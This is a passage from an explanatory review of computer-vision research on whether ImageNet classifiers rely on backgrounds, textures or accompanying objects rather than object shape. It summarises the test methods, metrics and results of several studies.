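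They then added random noise to the object or to the background, at seven strengths and ten times each. If *a*ₒ is the accuracy with noise on the object, *a*ᵦ the accuracy with noise on the background, and *ā* the average of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

(*a*ᵦ − *a*ₒ) / (2 × min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. If a network averages 95%, its two accuracies can't be more than 10 points apart, so the raw difference would make the location of the noise seem to hardly matter. Suppose a network scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background. The average is 70%, and the measure is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background.

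Noise on the object did more damage on average, but the effect varied greatly by class. For pictures of ships and birds, noise on the background often hurt several networks more. RIVAL10's bird class consists of goldfinches and house finches. Moayeri and colleagues looked for maps with high values outside the bird and found that these maps highlighted branches and bird feeders. For ships, they highlighted water and coasts.

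Unexpectedly, ResNets trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels had the lowest foreground sensitivity, well below that of ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers greyed out the background. Xiao and colleagues had likewise found that this kind of training didn't reduce the background gap. These networks have clean gradient maps, which could easily give the impression that they depend less on the background.

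In the noise test, the noise itself can lower accuracy, as a filler can, even if the network doesn't use the scenery. The background gap avoids this problem. The size of the noisy area is a smaller concern, because the results were nearly the same when Moayeri and colleagues gave the object and the background equal total amounts of noise.

Grad-CAM maps didn't reveal how widely the networks differed in their sensitivity to noise, because the maps' average overlap with the object was similar across networks. This fits Wang and Lu's finding that a background's influence often passes through the cells over the object.

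### Real photographs in unusual places

Researchers can avoid pasting by using photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. CounterAnimal, a dataset from 2024, contains pictures of 45 ImageNet animal classes from the nature-observation app iNaturalist. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part of the dataset shows animals in typical habitats and the other shows animals on uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CounterAnimal's creators designed it for CLIP models, so it is less informative about convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

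CLIP models do worse on the uncommon backgrounds, but the background may not be the reason. The two sets contain different photographs, so the animals may also be smaller, further away or in a different pose. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found a difference of more than 5 points for every CLIP model it tested. It then used masks to isolate the animals before classifying them. For some models the difference hardly changed, staying around 10 points for one and 6 for another, so reliance on the background can't fully explain it.

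Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by sorting the errors of one CLIP model. The model misclassified 32.1% of the common set and 46.6% of the uncommon set, but they attributed only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors, respectively, to the background. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. They sorted the errors with their own attribution method, so the reliability of these percentages depends on that of its maps.

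The same study used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. The CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, but it barely changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The average drop is hard to compare with the background gap because it was measured against the unedited photographs, so it includes the effect of any damage the editing did to the object. ImageNet-9 solves this problem by using same-class backgrounds.

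Large collections of altered images make such checks more important, because nobody can inspect every picture. *ImageNet-BG* (2025), with 434,121 test images sorted by background, grades its images on a five-step scale from "bad" to "very good". Researchers can check whether an effect persists when they use only the best images. This excludes visible mistakes, but they still need a comparison in which the pasting is the same and only the background's class differs.

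### Training on swapped backgrounds

If a network learns to use backgrounds because they predict the label, training it on images whose backgrounds don't predict the label should prevent this. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-9 composites with random backgrounds, which nearly closed the gap between its accuracy on those composites and on the original photographs. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 71.5%, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%.

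Most of that loss of nearly 13 points comes from training on pasted images, not from ignoring the background. A network trained on composites with *same-class* backgrounds, which it could still use as evidence, scored 75.0% on the originals, a loss of about 11 points. Making the backgrounds random lowered the score by about 2 more. The loss might be much smaller with better cut-outs, or with a mixture of composites and ordinary photographs.

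*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates the procedure for datasets without masks. A person marks which patches belong to the object in a few hundred images, and a small network learns to do the same for the rest. A generative model fills the holes in the backgrounds where the objects were. During training, the program resizes, shifts or rotates each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

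Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the hardest version, every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training got only 33.4% right in its worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. With swapped backgrounds the figure was 92.2%, and the best competing method reached 79.1%. That method used exact masks for all the training images, while theirs needed rough labels for only 287.

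The quality of the filling hardly mattered. Scrambled pixels or the average colour did only about 2 points worse than the generative model. Incomplete masks did much more harm. Accuracy fell sharply when the labels missed the edges of the birds, presumably because parts of the birds stayed in the backgrounds.

These results don't show what background swapping would do for an ImageNet classifier. Waterbirds images are composites, so a network trained on pasted birds is also tested on them, and the loss of accuracy that Xiao and colleagues measured on ordinary photographs can't appear. Roder and Schweighofer's other datasets were also synthetic, and each had only four classes. Among ImageNet's thousand classes, some objects would be hard to separate from their surroundings.

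A network that can no longer use the background may still rely on an accompanying object or on surface texture. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that methods designed to stop networks from using unintended cues perform poorly when an image contains several of them.

### Is using the background a mistake?

People also use their knowledge of a scene to recognise the objects in it, especially when they are blurred or partly hidden. Xiao and colleagues point this out, but they still think their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet photographs without the background. They didn't test any people, however, and people may still use the background even when they don't need it.

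For photographs like those in the training set, the background usually helps classification. Xiao and colleagues found that the background misled their network in only about 3% of the original images, far fewer than it helped to classify. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others.

The case against using the background is strongest when the network has to work in a different setting. A classifier that identifies waterbirds by the water will fail on a duck in a field, and its users may not know that it relies on the water. It is also hard to defend a network that lets the scenery override an object in plain view, as many did with airplanes in front of buildings. A network can sensibly use a feeder to decide between two blurred birds, but it shouldn't call a clearly visible crow a goldfinch because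 of the feeder. An attribution map that marks the feeder doesn't distinguish these cases, since the network uses the feeder in both.

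## Do the classifiers recognise texture rather than shape?

When an image combines the shape of one object with the surface of another, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by the surface, while people nearly always classify it by the shape. The networks still seem to use shape in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 loses most of its accuracy when researchers break up the contours by cutting a photograph into small pieces and shuffling them, but only about a fifth of it when they smooth the surfaces.

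Texture is harder to isolate than the background. A feeder is in a separate part of the photograph from the goldfinch, so a researcher can replace it without changing the bird. The bird's outline and plumage share the same pixels, so hiding the bird removes both, and a high value on the bird in an attribution map could reflect either. To separate them, researchers have to change the shape or texture of the whole object while keeping the other the same.

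### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which the two properties disagree. By texture they meant a region that looks statistically the same throughout, such as fur. By shape they meant all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside its outline. Their cue-conflict test works as follows:

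1. Choose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, car, bottle and clock.
2. Collect 160 pictures of single objects on white, ten per category, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so their "texture" is a picture of many bottles side by side.
3. Replace any picture that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 misclassifies.
4. Combine objects with textures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category give 1,280 in all.
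5. Leave out the images whose shape and texture belong to the same category, and record whether each answer matches the shape, the texture or neither.

ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat", with a probability of 71.1%. When the image was repainted to give the cat the skin of an elephant, the model's top label was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

Ten people took the same test. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing, and they then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of the 16 categories. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues translated the thousand ImageNet labels into the same 16 categories. They summarised the answers in one number:

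shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Another ten people showed a substantial shape bias even though the researchers had told them to ignore the shapes and name the textures.

The networks' preference depends more on how the researchers made the images than people's does. Style transfer covers both the object and the white background with texture, and Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) argue in *Err on the Side of Texture* that so much texture may itself push a network towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues also tried a version with texture only inside the object's silhouette. People again preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

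Geirhos and colleagues had earlier tested the networks on images with little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. However, the training data contained no such images, so the unfamiliar style could explain the errors. The researchers made the cue-conflict images to reduce this problem, since repainted pictures look more like photographs.

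### How much do small patches reveal?

A network might rely on texture because texture is usually enough to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), using a classifier that can't detect the shape of a large object. Their BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that processes small square patches separately. It gives each patch a score for every class, then averages the scores over the image, so a patch's position doesn't affect the result.

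With patches 17 pixels wide, the BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five classes for 80.5% of the images, about as often as AlexNet did. With patches 33 pixels wide, which cover about 2% of a standard 224-by-224-pixel image, it did so for 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

These patches contain more than texture, though. The ones that counted most towards "flamingo" showed beaks, which are small shapes, and those for "book jacket" showed the lettering on the cover. The BagNet results therefore show that *local* features, whether textures or small shapes, are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but not that an ordinary network uses only those features.

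Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks treat distant parts of an image independently. They covered widely spaced patches one at a time, then all together, and compared the drops in class score. In a BagNet, the separate drops add up exactly to the joint drop, because no patch affects the contribution of another. VGG-16 behaved almost the same way when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image.

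VGG-16's accuracy also fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when images were scrambled in a way that keeps local patterns but destroys their overall arrangement, although people find many of these images hard to recognise. The scrambling method matches statistics of a network's internal responses. It fails for ResNets and DenseNets, so this result may not extend to them.

Networks may learn texture easily partly because images contain so much of it. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* explains that far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than lie on its boundary.

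### Training on paintings, blur and larger crops

If networks prefer texture because it predicts ImageNet's labels, that preference should change when texture no longer predicts them. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur keeps its shape, but its new texture is unrelated to lemurs.

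A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches put the right label in its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images. When it was trained and tested on stylised images, that figure fell to 10.0%, so stylising had removed most of the information in very small patches. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images still reached 79.0% on them, and its shape bias in the cue-conflict test rose from 22% to 81%.

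This network's top prediction was correct for 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% for the standard ResNet-50. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the preference for shape remained after fine-tuning.

Classifiers can be made to rely more on shape without training them on paintings. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tests whether random cropping, a routine part of training, contributes to texture bias. At each step, the training program cuts out a random region, sometimes as small as 8% of the photograph's area, and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain fur but no outline, so fur becomes the more dependable cue. With central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5%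 to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then returned to random crops and added ordinary distortions to half the training images. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The larger crops covered at least 64% of the photograph. The last row adds both more frequent distortion and three times as much training.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Names the shape | Names the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
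|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Larger crops | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More distortion, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network classifies images by shape more often than by texture, even though its training included no paintings. Colour distortion and blur raised the shape bias by 11 points without reducing accuracy, but the later changes lowered accuracy by more than five points.

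### What the shape-bias ratio leaves out

In the first row of that table, the standard network named neither the shape nor the texture in about 40% of the images. The shape-bias ratio excludes those answers, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, illustrate this with two imaginary networks. One names the correct shape in 8% of the images and the correct texture in 2%. The other does so in 80% and 20%. Their shape biases are

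8 / (8 + 2) = 80% and 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

although the second network recognises both cues ten times as often. In the extreme case that *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* describes, a model that gets one shape right and no textures has a shape bias of 100%.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that the ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shape. For example, when Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 partly on images reduced to their edges, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 24.8%, mostly because it named the texture less often (38.9% of the time instead of 48.4%). It named the shape only slightly more often (12.8% instead of 11.7%).

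Kim and colleagues also object to limiting the answers to a few categories. Suppose that a network's three highest-scoring classes for an image are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, but the test allows only cat and dog. The test records "cat", even though the network scored rabbit highest. If the image has a cat's shape, that result counts as evidence that the network recognised the shape.

Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, average accuracy was 20% for shape and 30% for texture with restricted labels, and 4% and 21% with all the labels available. Shape therefore made up 40% of the two accuracies combined in the restricted test and 16% in the full one. Restricting the labels made these networks look less inclined towards texture, so correcting that fault wouldn't remove the original finding.

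A more basic problem is that many of the images are hard to recognise. Style transfer gives no control over the balance between shape and texture. In a picture that combines the shape of a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, Kim and colleagues found the keyboard unrecognisable. They also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures.

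Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture separately. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. With 300 source images per category, it is about five times the size of the original test. Agreement between people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

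The network ranks all its labels, and the score for each cue is the average of

1 / rank of the correct label

A correct label scores 1 divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 1/2. Kim and colleagues report the shape and texture scores separately as sensitivities. They also divide the texture score by the sum of the two to get a texture preference. For a standard ResNet-50, this preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test.

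They also compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes appeared much more shape-biased in the cue-conflict test. In REFINED-BIAS, their preference between shape and texture didn't change significantly, and they were no more sensitive to either. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be more sensitive to both.

The figure of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises clear shapes and clear textures about equally well. It doesn't refute Geirhos and colleagues, because REFINED-BIAS never puts the two cues in conflict. The figure also depends on the categories, which the researchers chose so that the two cues would be about equally recognisable. They support the new test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected from each kind of training, which is weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

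### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to forcing a choice between shape and texture. A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, and putting the two in conflict doesn't reveal how much the network relies on each. They instead used a cue-suppression test, which weakens one cue and measures the remaining accuracy.

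They took 800 ImageNet validation images in the same 16 categories. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To suppress global shape, the overall arrangement of an object, they cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

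| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 91% | 94% | 61% | 96% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. In a ResNet-50 they trained themselves, suppressing local shape hurt recognition of 88% of the thousand ImageNet classes more than suppressing texture did. The exceptions included zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall, which people would probably also recognise by their surfaces.

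The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this result supports. For the standard ResNet-50, suppressing texture reduced performance slightly more than suppressing global shape, so only the local test supports the case for shape. That test also damages the features that a BagNet uses. Each piece in a 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so about 98% of all possible 33-pixel patches straddle a cut. A network that relied only on small local features would probably fail this test too.

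Shuffling also adds sharp lines between the pieces, and a network can react to these as it does to grey or black filler. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the lines from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With a 4-by-4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 55% with shuffling. The lines therefore caused up to 19 of the 45 points lost to shuffling, although they also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXt V2 was much less sensitive to the lines. With an 8-by-8 grid, it kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 35% with shuffling.

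The modern training in the table used the same ResNet-50 design but ran for 600 passes through the data, with some image regions erased and some images blended or pasted together. Accuracy after local-shape suppression rose from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues warn that some of this gain may arise because these training images resemble the shuffled test images. A network trained on pasted images might tolerate cuts better without being better at recognising contours in intact photographs.

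### Are the two kinds of damage equal?

A larger loss from shuffling than from smoothing could simply mean that shuffling damaged the picture more. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put the two on a common scale.

They described every image by a fixed set of colour and pattern measurements that doesn't depend on the networks under test. From these they calculated

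*J* = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

which is high when images of the same category lie close together and far from the other categories. The damage from an alteration is then

1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images)

If blurring halves *J*, the damage is 0.5. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them with grid distortion to suppress shape, using many strengths of each. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

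Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, so matching the damage may not be the reason for the reversal. They replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no cuts, and the edge-preserving filter with a plain blur. Even in their unmatched comparison, which used one fixed strength of each, blur reduced accuracy more than warping did for four of the five networks. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping. EfficientNet was the exception, keeping 75% with blur and 73% with warping.

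Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture. On one of Jiang and colleagues' measures of shape, which compares the direction and strength of edges before and after blurring, the blurred images scored only 0.57, where 1 means unchanged. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore come from weakened contours. The measurements behind the scale may also miss information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues accept that the scale makes the alterations easier to compare but not equivalent, and that the conclusion holds only for the alterations they tested.

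### Textures in unaltered photographs

Hoak and colleagues showed networks pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, fluffy or honeycombed, and recorded which object classes the networks predicted for each. They then decided which texture a real, unaltered photograph contained by comparing the network's output for the photograph with its typical output for each texture and choosing the closest match.

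Accuracy on ImageNet validation images was up to 66% higher when a photograph contained the dominant texture of its class than when it contained a different texture. In ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks often misclassify, more than 90% of the images had a texture that didn't match their true class. In several of these, ResNet50 had labelled unrelated objects "honeycomb".

Part of the link between mismatched textures and errors comes from the method itself. It identifies the texture from the network's own prediction, so it will tend to assign the honeycomb texture to a photograph that the network mistakes for a honeycomb, whatever caused the mistake. Hoak and colleagues checked the textures with ten graduate students, who chose the same one of four options in 61% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. The method therefore detects visible textures to some extent, but the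 link is probably weaker than the figures suggest.

### Preference, reliance and the size of a shape

Cue-conflict and cue-suppression tests can give opposite answers for the same network without either being wrong. For example, a goldfinch's plumage might add 6 points to a network's goldfinch score and its outline 5, while no competing class scores more than 4. Either cue is enough on its own, so removing one doesn't reduce accuracy. In an image that combines goldfinch plumage with a crow's outline, the outline might add 5 points to the crow score, and the network would choose "goldfinch" by 6 points to 5. If every image worked like this, the network would have a shape bias of 0% but lose no accuracy when the texture cue was removed.

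Cue-conflict tests measure *preference*, meaning which cue decides the answer when shape and texture disagree, while suppression tests measure *reliance*, meaning how much accuracy depends on a cue when the others remain. A network can also contain shape information that affects neither result. Hermann and colleagues extracted more shape information from a network's later layers than its answers reflected.

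The two sides also use the word "shape" for features of different sizes. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that convolutional networks remain biased towards texture, and the accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes most evidence for a shape bias to local fragments of contour. The main result of Burgert and colleagues also concerns local shape, so on this point the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether recognising an ear by its outline should count as recognising shape.

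Suppression tests provide little evidence about whether classifiers use global shape. When researchers shuffled nine large pieces of each image, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. People kept 97%, even though they can see whole objects, so keeping most of its accuracy doesn't show that a classifier hardly uses the overall arrangement. A piece 75 pixels wide may contain a dog's entire head, which is enough to identify the dog.

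*Visual Anagrams* uses a better test for this purpose. It arranges the same 16 square patches to form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. The texture is the same in both pictures, so a classifier can tell the animals apart only by how the patches are arranged.

### Do the data or the architecture cause the preference?

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the texture bias to the training data, because the same ResNet-50 design relied mainly on shape after training on repainted images. The cause can't be specific to ImageNet, however, because they found a similar bias in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs.

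Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. One set showed large letters made of many copies of a different small letter, so the large letter was the shape and the small one the texture. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet learned the large letters with less data and in less time. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the preference for texture comes mainly from training on ImageNet.

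Kayyam disagrees and attributes the preference for texture to convolution. Each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so the network starts from fine local patterns. Pooling, the step that keeps only the strongest response in an area, then discards the exact positions that define a global shape. In his view, more data or more varied training images can change a network's answers but not this mechanism, so the preference will return when the images change.

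In his experiment, the training images showed squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to classify every image. The images were 28 pixels wide, and the shapes varied randomly in size and position. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 of these images, with no distortions, then swapped the textures. Accuracy collapsed because the predictions followed the texture. The networks also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape, so the conflict and suppression tests both showed that they relied more on texture.

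This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues, because only shape predicted the label for their networks, while Kayyam's could use either shape or texture. At least with these stimuli, convolutional networks seem able to learn shape when necessary but more likely to use texture when both work equally well.

Applying this result to ImageNet needs an argument that Kayyam doesn't give. His images are small and synthetic, with two classes and one perfectly reliable texture for each. In ImageNet, a thousand classes share textures and shapes to varying degrees, and neither cue is perfectly reliable. His networks were also new and briefly trained, so they can't show what a ResNet-50 learns from more than a million photographs.

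The experiment doesn't show that convolution causes the preference for texture either. Kayyam also tested a vision transformer and an MLP, a network that connects its units to all the pixels without local filters. Both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. He notes that in an MLP any reliance on texture must come from the data. The stimuli may be causing the preference, because stripes, for instance, fill the whole square while the outline takes up only a few pixels.

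His stronger evidence that architecture has an effect comes from a convolutional network modified to keep most of its units inactive. With the same data and training, it relied more on shape. The improvement disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing pictures, so he presents the result as a sign that design can matter, not as a solution.

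de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, also suggest a role for architecture. They found that three vision transformers represented textures in similar ways, but a convolutional network represented them differently. How a network represents textures doesn't determine whether it will prefer them to shapes, though. Hermann and colleagues found that image-recognition models with attention in place of convolution had about the same texture bias as ordinary convolutional networks.

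For networks trained on photographs, there is stronger evidence that training influences reliance on texture than that architecture does. In an ImageNet comparison by Burgert and colleagues, two ResNet-50 networks with different training kept 28% and 62% of their accuracy after local shape was removed from the images. ConvNeXt, which has a different architecture but similarly modern training, kept 61%. They also trained a ResNet-50 on satellite images, and it depended more on texture than the versions trained on everyday photographs.

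## Which accompanying objects and marks can trigger a class?

An ImageNet network can mistake a bird feeder for a hummingbird, graffiti for a freight car, or eucalyptus leaves for a koala, even when the photograph doesn't contain the object it names. Chinese watermarks raise the score for "carton" and several other classes. Unlike texture, these cues are not part of the object, so researchers can look for photographs that show the cue without the object. Networks of different designs often respond to the same cues, which suggests that the associations come from the training photographs.

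### Splitting a class score into components

Researchers have to find such cues before they can test them, and any of the thousand classes could have several. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all the classes for them by splitting each class score into components and asking a person what each component responds to.

The last layer of a ResNet-50 computes a class score from 2,048 features, which are numbers that summarise the photograph:

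*f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *h*ⱼ(*x*) + *b*

Here *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the value of feature *j*, *w*ⱼ is its weight for the class, and *b* is a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues listed the 2,048 products *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ(*x*) for every training image of a class. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which such lists vary most. This turns the class score into

*f*(*x*) = average score + α₁(*x*) + α₂(*x*) + …

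where the average covers the training images of the class, and each α is the amount by which one component moves the score above or below that average. For "hummingbird", the second component responds to feeders. A feeder is visible in 15% of the class's training images, and another 15% show part of one.

To find out what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels, within a fixed limit, to make α as large as possible. With an ordinary network this produces meaningless noise, so they used a robust ResNet-50, one trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to pixels. For the second hummingbird component, the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird.

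Each class had 2,048 components, which were too many to inspect, so Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 that varied most and kept the ten whose generated images received the highest probability for the class. A machine-learning researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images with the highest α consistently showed the same thing, and Grad-CAM mostly highlighted areas off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours altogether. A second person checked the results and removed the cases on which the two disagreed, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

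The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only ten components per class in one network, and the Grad-CAM condition could exclude cues that act through the cells over the object, as backgrounds often do.

### A feeder without a hummingbird

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class when no object of that class is in the picture. A hummingbird feeder that only slightly raises the hummingbird score when a bird is sitting on it may do no harm. Validation accuracy is unlikely to reveal whether a feeder can trigger the class alone, because feeders appear in the training images only with the label "hummingbird".

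Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the class object. They ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages by the value of a component and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph if it did not show the class object and three ordinary networks (ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B) also predicted the class. This left 77 photographs for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car". Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers, so they added pictures of feeders from Flickr.

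This test needs no pasting, noise or filler, but it uses photographs selected partly by the networks' own predictions. It shows that feeders can trigger "hummingbird", but not how often they do. In a smaller test without this selection, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten pictures each of bird feeders, US flags and canal-side buildings. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", seven of the flags "flagpole" and eight of the buildings "gondola". Thirty pictures and one network can give only a rough estimate of how often this happens.

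ImageNet has no class for bird feeders, and the classifier has no "none of these" option, so "hummingbird" may be the best of the thousand labels for an empty feeder. But all four networks also predicted "hummingbird" for two photographs of bees on a feeder, even though the bees were visible and "bee" is an ImageNet class. Water jets cause a similar error. They appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the networks label many fountains "fireboat".

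### Subtracting the spurious part

Since the class score is a sum, Neuhaus and colleagues could correct it by leaving out the spurious components. Their method, SpuFix, computes

corrected score = *f*(*x*) − Σ max(α(*x*), 0)

where the sum covers only the components that the two people marked as spurious. Suppose that hummingbird photographs score 10 on average. For an empty feeder, the feeder component might add 3 and the missing bird subtract 4, for a score of 9. SpuFix removes the 3 and leaves 6.

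The method needs no retraining or new labels. Another network has different features, so to apply the method there, a program finds the direction in them that varies most closely with the original component over the class's training images.

The correction is incomplete because α measures the distance from an average that already includes some credit for feeders, and an empty feeder keeps that credit. In the test with ten pictures of each kind, wrong answers fell from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for canal-side buildings and from seven to none for flags.

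For larger comparisons, Neuhaus and colleagues made Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature without the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. A network's score is the chance that it assigns a class a higher probability on a random validation image of that class than on a random photograph of the feature alone, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that ignores the features should score 1.

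SpuFix raised this score from 0.630 to 0.763 for the robust network, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of that loss appropriate, because in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" cropping often removes the object, and the network can then get the label right only from the context. The gains were smaller for ordinary networks, from 0.851 to 0.860 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.803 to 0.819 for ConvNeXt-L.

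A model can score high and still make many errors, because the score is based on comparing probabilities, not on which class ranks first. One version of ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on "quill", but assigned that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting without a quill.

### Why an earlier search gave a different list

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had already searched 232 classes for spurious features. They also used a robust ResNet-50 but examined its 2,048 features individually instead of combining them into components. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight and kept the five features with the largest products.

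Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each feature using the images in which it was strongest and maps of where it responded. If most of them said the highlighted area was on a separate object or in the background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious. They found 160 spurious features in 93 classes, such as fingers for "Band Aid".

They used the response maps as masks on 65 training images for each feature, then added noise to either the spurious areas or the core areas, which show the object itself. For "drake", a male duck, a standard ResNet-50 lost more than 40% of its accuracy with noise on a spurious area and less than 5% with noise on a core area. Across all classes, noise on spurious areas and noise on core areas reduced accuracy about equally in the four standard networks they tested.

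Even if adding noise to different regions lowers accuracy equally, the classifier may not rely on those regions equally, since noise can cause errors by itself and the masks are imprecise. In one example, the map covered both a cougar and some wires, although the feature responded only to the wires.

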